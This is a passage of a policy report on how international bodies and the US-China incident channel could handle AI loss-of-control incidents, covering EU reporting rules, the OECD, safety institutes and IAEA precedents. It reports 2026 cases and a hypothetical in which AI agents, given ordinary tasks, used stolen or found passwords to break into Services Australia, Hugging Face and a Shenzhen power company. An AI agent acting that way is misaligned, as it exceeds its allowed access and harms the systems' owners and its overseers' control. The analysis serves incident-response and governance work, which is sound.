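The text affirms the UN's central role in international discussion of AI. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, it also covers technology transfer to poorer countries, digital sovereignty and the gap between countries with and without digital industries. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, Kommersant reports, and Brazil, India and China voted in favour.

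EconoTimes lists the opponents' reasons. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the European Union, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates that the Panel and the Dialogue already had. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second Dialogue.

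The vote is therefore a poor guide to how many governments want an international response to loss of control. Norway voted against the draft two months after helping to launch a proposal for an international agency on frontier AI. Australia also criticized it, despite the Medicare break-in. These governments rejected a Russian text about development. A different text on accidents might win many of their votes, though the United States would still oppose it.

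The full Assembly will consider the draft in December. Even if it passes again, it will not bind any government.

The First Committee handles cyber norms, while the Second Committee discusses AI mainly as a tool for development. If an AI agent broke into a government ministry, the state might therefore have to raise the break-in with the First Committee and the agent with the Second.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

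China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, at an annual AI conference in Shanghai, and launched it there a year later. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that 29 countries signed up at the launch, most of them low- or middle-income. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives.

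The organisation emphasises technology transfer and development, which many of these countries most want from an AI body because they have little computing power of their own. It gives safety less attention than Western initiatives do, and it has no known procedure for reporting or investigating incidents.

It could still become useful after an incident involving a Chinese developer, because governments that depend on Chinese models could raise a complaint there with officials they already know. But the state with the most influence over the organisation would also be the developer's home country, as with NATO and American companies. A government that relied on China for technology might hesitate to press the matter in public.

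American developers are outside its reach, so it could not have helped with any of the disclosed incidents of 2026. It also gives states dissatisfied with Western initiatives an alternative. That may make a single worldwide arrangement harder to negotiate, though many of its signatories had not previously taken part in any such initiative.

### The network of national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not a founding member. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute coordinates the network.

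The network's new name reflects politics as well as purpose. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced its safety institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Trump administration has been wary of the word "safety" and can more easily support a network devoted to measurement.

The members run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare their methods. In 2025 they tested agents for the first time, checking whether the agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The exercise was meant to improve the tests and did not certify any model as safe. This work matters for loss of control because governments would find it harder to dismiss a result that several institutes had obtained independently than an accusation based on one country's private test.

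The network has no inspectors and no legal powers. Any access to unreleased models comes from agreements between companies and individual institutes. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, notes that the British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the leading laboratories, and asks why the other 191 UN members should not get the same assurance. He proposes a small UN testing unit, to which companies would extend their existing agreements.

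Such a unit could give poorer countries an independent opinion at modest cost. But companies could withdraw at any time, and the unit would need staff with skills the companies pay very highly for. A company might also reasonably worry about security if many governments could send people to examine its models. The existing institutes limit that risk because each works mainly for one government.

After an incident, the institutes could repeat the developer's tests under proper isolation to see whether the agents' behaviour came from the model or from a faulty set-up. If the British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes all saw the same behaviour, poor test design at one company would be a less convincing explanation. The institutes could repeat the tests only if the developer gave them the model, including any unreleased version.

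### Technical standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, works on a narrower part of the problem. Biometric Update reports that in July 2026 the ITU launched a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, with backing from 54 governments. The group's specifications go to the committee that writes the ITU's security standards, where projects on AI agents rose from eight to 25 in a year. They cover how an agent proves who is responsible for it, what records it leaves behind and how an operator can suspend it.

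If such standards had required every agent to identify its operator when it connected to a website, Services Australia could have seen in its own logs that the visitor belonged to OpenAI. But an agent that had started using stolen passwords might also hide its identity, so the standards would be most reliable for agents that were still behaving normally. They would also need the support of national laws, because the ITU cannot require anyone to follow its standards or punish those who do not.

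### The OECD's incident records

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has done the most to give governments a common vocabulary for AI incidents. Under its definitions of May 2024, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

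- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that would cover most near misses. An agent that broke into a server and copied nothing important would probably count as a hazard, and an official could record it without proving that anyone had been harmed.

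The OECD runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards. Its software collects news articles from around the world and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The monitor is useful for following trends, but it includes only what journalists have reported. For example, it could not have included the Medicare break-in until Albanese made it public.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It is a template for governments writing their own reporting rules, and companies do not have to file anything with the OECD. If Australia, the European Union and American states all used the same fields, officials could combine their records and notice when several countries had encountered the same behaviour. However, the framework does not oblige anyone to share records.

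The OECD also publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 20 organisations in the first round, in April 2025. The answers describe how a company says it handles incidents in general, so they are a poor substitute for notice of a particular incident, but a government could compare them with what the company later did.

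### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. This had not happened by the end of 2025.

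The Framework Convention on AI requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected, and consider whether to suspend or ban uses they judge incompatible with those standards. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the same duties or deal with the risks by other means.

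Two exceptions limit the treaty's value after a loss-of-control incident. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test, so a government that wanted to use the treaty would have to argue that the test could have caused such interference. That argument would be stronger for the Medicare break-in, which reached non-public data held by a health agency.

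Parties will report to a conference of all the members on what they have done, and should share information about AI that may significantly affect human rights. The conference can discuss a government's failure and make recommendations. It has no inspectors or court and deals only with governments, so someone in Australia or Canada whose records an AI agent had copied would still need to sue at home.

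### The EU's duty to report, step by step

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a cross-border duty to report a loss-of-control incident. It applies to companies based anywhere in the world if they offer their models in the EU. The duty has been in force since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. It works as follows:

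1. The company establishes whether its model counts. The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.
2. The company identifies a "serious incident". The legal definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.
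3. It reports to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, and to national authorities "as appropriate". The Act says only that it must do so "without undue delay".
4. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns this into days. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.
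5. While the incident remains unresolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. It files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.
6. The AI Office can follow up. It may demand documents, test the model itself or through independent experts, and require the company to reduce the risk. In the last resort the Commission can restrict the model or take it off the European market.
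7. If a company breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if it refuses to hand over information or gives false answers. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The code's deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, not from the incident itself, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them closely. The code requires signatories to look for incidents, but an outsider will find it hard to prove that a company should have noticed one sooner.

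Most leading American developers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Companies outside the code must still obey the Act, but they may propose their own way to comply, and the Commission would have to argue what "undue delay" means in their case.

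Warnings can come from the company, but also from a panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office. The panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert can lead the Commission to open an assessment. The UN's Panel has no comparable right to trigger an official inquiry.

### How the EU's rules fit the cases of 2026

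If the Medicare break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five days would have ended by 17 August, since OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia more than three weeks after 17 August. In the Hugging Face case, it went public a day after identifying its own agents, well within the limit.

It is uncertain whether either case was reportable. The code sets the five-day deadline, but the Act's definition of a serious incident lists only harms, and a break-in that exposed no sensitive records may not have caused serious enough harm. The Act also covers models that a company has put on the European market, and according to its preamble, a model that the developer uses purely for internal work usually falls outside the duty, as long as that use does not affect people's rights. The Medicare agent was internal. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face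 included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so the law might cover only part of that attack.

This is a serious gap, because the best-documented loss-of-control incidents of 2026 came from testing and internal research. But the code asks its signatories to manage risks during development as well as after release, so the AI Office could argue for a broad reading. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, companies would have a legal argument for not reporting such incidents, though a cautious company would report them anyway.

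The report also goes only to Brussels. Officials must protect the company's confidential information, and the Act does not require them to warn governments outside the EU. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in by 17 August, the AI Office might have known about it for weeks before Australia did. The office would probably have urged the company to tell the Australians. To serve the victim, a reporting rule would also have to require notice to the affected country.

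Companies in one part of the world must already report AI incidents to officials in another, with deadlines and penalties, which is more than the Biological Weapons Convention or the UN's cyber norms provide. Accascina wrote in summer 2026 that no shared arrangement existed for reporting AI incidents across borders, and strictly speaking that is still true. Governments could build on the existing requirements by agreeing to pass such reports to one another.

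American rules are narrower. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. A loss of control qualifies under the law only if it kills or injures someone, so the Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified on that ground.

Other critics think any duty to report incidents comes too late. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues, in a paper described by Biometric Update, that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the danger before anything reportable has happened. He proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator before releasing a model with serious cyber abilities if they can foresee who would be exposed. This would suit misuse better than the incidents of 2026, in which the agents escaped before any release. To catch those, a regulator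 would also need notice before risky internal tests.

### The five tasks

The AI Office is the body best placed to receive notice, because only it sets reporting deadlines and can penalize failure to report. It covers only companies that sell in Europe and events that meet the legal definition. The OECD's monitor covers incidents worldwide, but only after they become public. A victim outside the EU can write to any of these bodies, but none is required to act.

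The arrangement is weakest in the help it offers. None of the bodies keeps a team that could travel to a ministry after an AI agent had entered its systems. The national institutes have the right expertise, and one of them could lend staff to another country if its government agreed. The fund that Guterres announced is meant to help poorer countries build capacity, which might give them people who could at least read and check a developer's account. That is still far off, because some governments cannot yet count on having the money to attend the meetings, which was Zambia's reason for abstaining in November.

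On paper, the AI Office has the strongest powers to investigate. It can test the model and ask for the training and test records that outsiders lacked in the Hugging Face case. But its staff are new to this work, and a company can challenge its demands in court. The UN's Panel can place an incident in the context of wider research, and its 40 members give its conclusions a legitimacy in developing countries that a Brussels office or an American research group would not have. The two would complement each other if the AI Office could share its findings, but confidentiality rules would make that difficult.

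None of these bodies is tasked with declaring who is legally responsible. The AI Office can find that a company broke the AI Act, but that finding would not establish that the company owes damages to a foreign ministry or that the American government failed in a duty to Australia.

Only the AI Office can compel a company to act, and its strongest measure is to close the European market to a model. That would not stop an agent running on a server in Texas, though few developers would want to lose access to that market. The government of the country where a developer is based can do more. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. After about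 two weeks, according to Accascina, the Commerce Department allowed roughly a hundred American institutions to use the more capable model again, and European officials complained that decisions made in Washington now determined what they could use.

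## The US-China channel and accidents mistaken for attacks

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so those two governments can do the most to stop a runaway agent. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an apparent attack is an accident.

### The first guess

Defenders usually see an intrusion before they know who is behind it. A rented server, a stolen password and a series of commands look much the same whether they come from an intelligence service, a criminal gang or an AI agent that nobody told to break in. Officials still have to decide whom to call. If they suspect a state, they alert the military and perhaps their allies, who may ask whether the damage reaches the threshold for collective defence. If they suspect criminals, they call the police. If they don't consider that an AI agent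 may be responsible, they won't look for a developer who can stop it.

The first guess about who is behind a cyber intrusion can be wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the Gulf, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli.

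Washington and Beijing each have reasons to suspect the other. American agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden in energy and water networks so it could disrupt them in a future conflict. In 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps its national time. A speech published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that governments that distrust each other this much could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

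### An American agent in a Chinese power company

Suppose an American laboratory asks an internal AI agent to compare electricity use in Asian cities. The agent cannot get the data it needs, finds a password and enters the network of a power company in Shenzhen. The hours below count from when it enters the network.

- Hour 0: It is 9 a.m. in Shenzhen and 8 p.m. the previous evening in Washington. The laboratory's computers are recording everything the agent does, but nobody is reading the records.
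- Hour 4: The company's staff notice an intruder reading files about control systems faster than a person could. They can see that the server belongs to an American cloud provider, but not who rented it.
- Hour 6: The company disconnects the affected machines and calls the national response team. Officials in Beijing know that an intruder from America studied the electricity network and damaged nothing, which is also how preparations for sabotage would look.
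- Hour 8: Beijing sends a message through the channel with the server's address and the times of the intrusion, and asks Washington to stop it. It is 4 a.m. in Washington, so the message may wait until morning unless someone is on duty.
- Hour 10: An American duty officer asks the cloud provider who rented the server, and asks the military and intelligence agencies whether the operation is theirs. The agencies may not want to tell a civilian official about a secret operation, which makes a denial from that official less reliable.
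- Hour 14: The provider names the laboratory. Its engineers search for the address, find the agent and stop it.
- Hour 18: Washington tells Beijing that a private company's agent was responsible, that it has stopped, and which files it copied.

This timetable is optimistic, given how long OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins to its own agents. An exact address and time would make the search much faster, but only if the right company received them.

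If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent entered an American water company's network, Beijing could probably stop it quickly, because it has great power over Chinese firms. For the same reason, Washington would find it hard to believe that the Chinese government was not involved. Many Chinese developers also publish models that anyone can download, so an intruder using a Chinese model might be a criminal in a third country. Beijing could then truthfully say it did not know who was running the model.

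### What a message can prove

By hour 18, Washington can prove that it has the intruder's records by listing files that Beijing has not mentioned. It can also prove that it controls the agent by announcing the minute at which the activity will stop and then stopping it on time. Neither proves that the break-in was an accident, because an intelligence service that had carried it out deliberately could do both.

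The laboratory's records would show that it had set a harmless task, but Beijing might suspect they were forged. A developer can make later forgery detectable by regularly giving an outsider a digital fingerprint of its logs, because any change to the logs would produce a different fingerprint. Fingerprints would not rule out a cover story prepared in advance.

Other evidence would be harder to stage. If the same agent had also entered a bushfire archive in Australia and a library in Canada, an intelligence plot against China's electricity supply would be a poor explanation. A message would be most convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything, since a spy has little reason to report a successful break-in. Developers therefore need to monitor their agents well enough to find an intrusion before the victim does.

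A government may reject even a detailed explanation of an accident. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said its planners had picked the wrong building, and in June it sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain the error in detail. China rejected the explanation. The United States later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and relations recovered although the two governments never agreed on what had happened. Compensation and an end to the intrusion might also settle a dispute over an AI accident, even if the evidence did not convince the other government.

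### What the two governments announced

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the American presidency changed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

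Trump and Xi added the incident channel at their Washington summit in September. The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical apart from Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a working group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the American side gave no details of any agreement.

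Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the American preparation, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes a broader remark from Xi about keeping AI under human control, but does not mention the incident channel.

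| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks agreed in September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen | Humans always involved (Bessent) | Not in Xinhua's account |
| AI in general, Shenzhen | At least minimal safeguards (Trump) | AI always under human control (Xi) |

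AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. Under the narrower wording, an army could let AI agents choose targets for small cyber operations, the kind most easily confused with accidents. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

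Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved but would decide very little. The promise does not apply to a private laboratory's agent, so it would not prevent the accident in Shenzhen. But if both sides kept it, an intrusion that no human had ordered would be less likely to be a major military operation.

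### What they left undefined

The governments have not said what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. When a reporter in Shenzhen asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

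*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research by Karson and Koh at IAPS, an American policy institute, proposes limiting the channel to sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. That limit would keep routine break-ins from overwhelming the staff, but it would also exclude the Medicare case and probably the first hours in Shenzhen, when nothing had broken. A better test for this purpose might be whether the other government could reasonably mistake the event for an attack.

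It is also unclear who would answer a message. Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that China pair its foreign ministry with its internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts. Fudan University researchers, citing Reuters, wrote before the May summit that the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating AI issues. Those teams meet often, which helps, but the same officials argue about tariffs and chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and a dispute like that might lead a government to answer slowly.

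Neither government has said what should follow an alert. Bessent described a way for each government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the Shenzhen example, the power company noticed the agent before the agent's developer did, so the channel would also need a procedure for questions from the victim, with a deadline for a first reply.

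By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for that month's exchange, and they do not appear to have published any result since. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Earlier arrangements between rivals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link. They chose a teleprinter over a telephone so that each side would have a written text to translate and consider. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. Israel said the attack was a mistake. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship had been sent to investigate, not to join the war.

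The two governments went further in the Accidents Agreement of September 1971. Each promised to:

- guard its own nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use;
- notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless if it was its own;
- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems, and this could create such a risk;
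- announce in advance missile launches beyond its territory in the other's direction.

In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each government could also ask the other for information. This agreement is a good model for AI because the danger of a misunderstanding is enough to trigger a notice, so a government can send one before it knows the cause. It also requires the owner of the weapon to act. But the governments owned the weapons and knew where they were. The agent in Shenzhen belongs to a company, and that company's government may not know the agent exists. An AI version would need national laws requiring developers to report quickly and to stop an agent when told to.

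A notice also has to reach the people monitoring for attacks. In January 1995 Norway informed Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice did not reach Russia's radar operators. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear response before it became clear that the rocket was no threat.

Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate defence line need 48 hours' notice. China left that line dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and again in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the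 United States. Karson and Koh say that China never formally suspended the line, while UA.News says that it did and that contacts stayed limited after the two sides agreed in November 2023 to resume them.

Chinese officials have argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. That objection is weaker for AI accidents, which neither side wants. In the Shenzhen example, Beijing also needs the answer, so staying silent would hurt its own power company. Beijing would be more tempted to stay silent if a Chinese AI agent had caused the damage, because a reply might amount to an admission. The channel would be least reliable in a crisis over Taiwan, when each side would be quickest to assume an attack.

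### The most likely forum and the states outside it

Despite this record, the channel has better political prospects than any wider arrangement. Both presidents have endorsed it, and it needs no treaty, secretariat or UN vote. It also fits Trump's rejection of global AI rules, because it would let the two governments exchange warnings without restricting either. For this reason, Karson and Koh recommend keeping it voluntary. The Center for American Progress (2026), a policy institute, argues that recent rogue AI incidents make talks on loss of control urgent even though the two countries distrust each other.

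A commentary on China-US Focus questions the value of an AI hotline because earlier crisis lines worked so badly. That is a good reason not to depend on a hotline but a weak reason not to build one, since it costs little. Regular use might also help, because staff who had spoken every month would know whom to call in an emergency. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body modelled on the two countries' regular talks about military safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

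The more serious objection is that the channel leaves out everyone else. The United States and China could settle an incident between themselves while an agent was still active in a third country.

Other states might obtain their own channels if they have warnings to offer in return. France signed an accidents agreement with the Soviet Union in 1976, and Britain did so in 1977. Both had nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union wanted warnings from them too. Kenya has no frontier developer whose mistakes worry the United States, so it has little to offer in exchange for a warning. A simple remedy would be for the United States and China to promise to inform any third state affected by an incident they discuss, though neither has suggested this.

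If the aim is to prevent a war, the US-China channel covers the two governments between which a mistake would be most dangerous. It would do little in the more common case, where a company's AI agent enters the systems of a smaller state that needs information and has no plans to retaliate.

### The five tasks

The channel is mainly for receiving notices, and could receive them faster than any UN body if both sides staff it around the clock. A notice would go only to the other government, and nothing published so far requires either side to send one.

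Neither government has promised to send help. The most useful help after an accident would be a list of the machines the agent entered and the passwords it obtained, along with a way to recognise any copies of it. Each government may hesitate to explain its weaknesses to the other, so a victim might accept this information but refuse foreign engineers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

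Any investigation would rely on what each side chose to share. Godek and Elmgren propose a post-incident review, which would let experts compare the victim's logs with the developer's. Repeated reviews would show each government how far it could trust the other's records.

Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel and deal with clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. This would make officials more willing to use the channel, but in the Shenzhen example Beijing most wants to know whose agent it was. Washington could confirm whose it was without accepting legal responsibility, as it did in effect when it paid for the damage to China's embassy in Belgrade.

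Neither side could use the channel to compel the other to act. If Washington refused to stop the agent, Beijing would be left with sanctions, retaliation or a complaint to the Security Council, where it would face an American veto.

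## How the IAEA works and what an AI version would need

The IAEA in Vienna handles both inspections and accidents for nuclear technology. Neither the US-China channel nor any UN forum lets outsiders inspect an AI company or requires a government to report an AI accident to the country harmed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have each pointed to the IAEA as an example for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

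The IAEA's inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, under a system called safeguards. Separately, its emergency staff pass on warnings of nuclear accidents and arrange help. Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" borrow from the inspectors' work, although the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 looked more like accidents.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

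In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, an American report proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under one international authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote most of it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN. Under his plan, the authority would own or manage uranium mines and plants everywhere, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked.

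The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the American weapons destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Soviet leaders thought the plan would lock in an American lead, and by the end of 1946 it had effectively failed. Homeland Security News Wire compares their suspicion with China's reaction to recent calls for an AI slowdown.

President Eisenhower proposed something smaller in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain also had bombs, so a ban on national programmes was out of reach. Instead, governments would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. *EE.UU. y otras Grandes Potencias tratarán de meter al genio* (Abel, 2026) compares the present situation in AI to that moment. The IAEA's statute took effect on 29 July 1957, and the agency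 started work in Vienna's Grand Hotel (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*).

Accascina argues that Washington and Moscow created the IAEA because both came to prefer being able to see each other's work. This overstates what they agreed to, since the early IAEA did not inspect either country's weapons programme. They also shared an interest in stopping other countries from building bombs.

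That interest led governments to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) did not have to accept inspections, though all five later opened some civilian sites voluntarily.

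IAEA safeguards expanded slowly. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency.

### How safeguards work

A state that has joined the treaty signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The work then proceeds as follows:

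1. Declaration: the state lists its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant that handles it.
2. Accounting: each plant records what arrives, leaves and remains, and the state sends the figures to Vienna.
3. Surveillance: inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits.
4. Inspection: inspectors compare the records with what they find, measure the material and may take swabs that reveal traces of undeclared work.
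5. Evaluation: analysts in Vienna compare the results with satellite images and public sources, and judge whether the declaration is both correct and complete.
6. Decision: if the Director General reports a breach, the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, votes on whether the state has broken its agreement.
7. Referral: the Board reports the breach to the Security Council, which can order sanctions.

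The accounting step uses a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90. It should end with 310. If inspectors measure 309, one kilogram is unaccounted for, which may be a measurement error. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, so a gap of that size would be alarming.

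Material accounting has limits even for plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, accounting alone cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

The Board decides by majority, so no single government can block a finding, unlike under the Biological Weapons Convention. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3. The Council imposed sanctions that December, because all five permanent members agreed. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. A year later the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, was offering to verify any nuclear deal between Iran and the United States (The Korea Times, *IAEA chief highlights verification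 role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal*, 2026).

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear complex at Tuwaitha without finding anything seriously wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers to search the country. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work at Tuwaitha. Before the war, inspectors had checked what Iraq declared and had little means of finding what it left out.

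In 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that inspectors could ask for special inspections at undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives more information and lets inspectors into more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

Neither change can force a government to cooperate. In 1993 the agency asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites after samples contradicted the country's declaration. North Korea refused, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. States also choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, so the most worrying ones can decline the most intrusive inspections, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

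Researchers who want an AI inspectorate tend to describe the IAEA's record generously. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors then confirmed what it was for, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency with uncovering the work. The inspectors were essential because few governments would have acted on the exiles' word alone, but they relied on others to tell them where to look.

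The safeguards staff also have more to do on a limited budget, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

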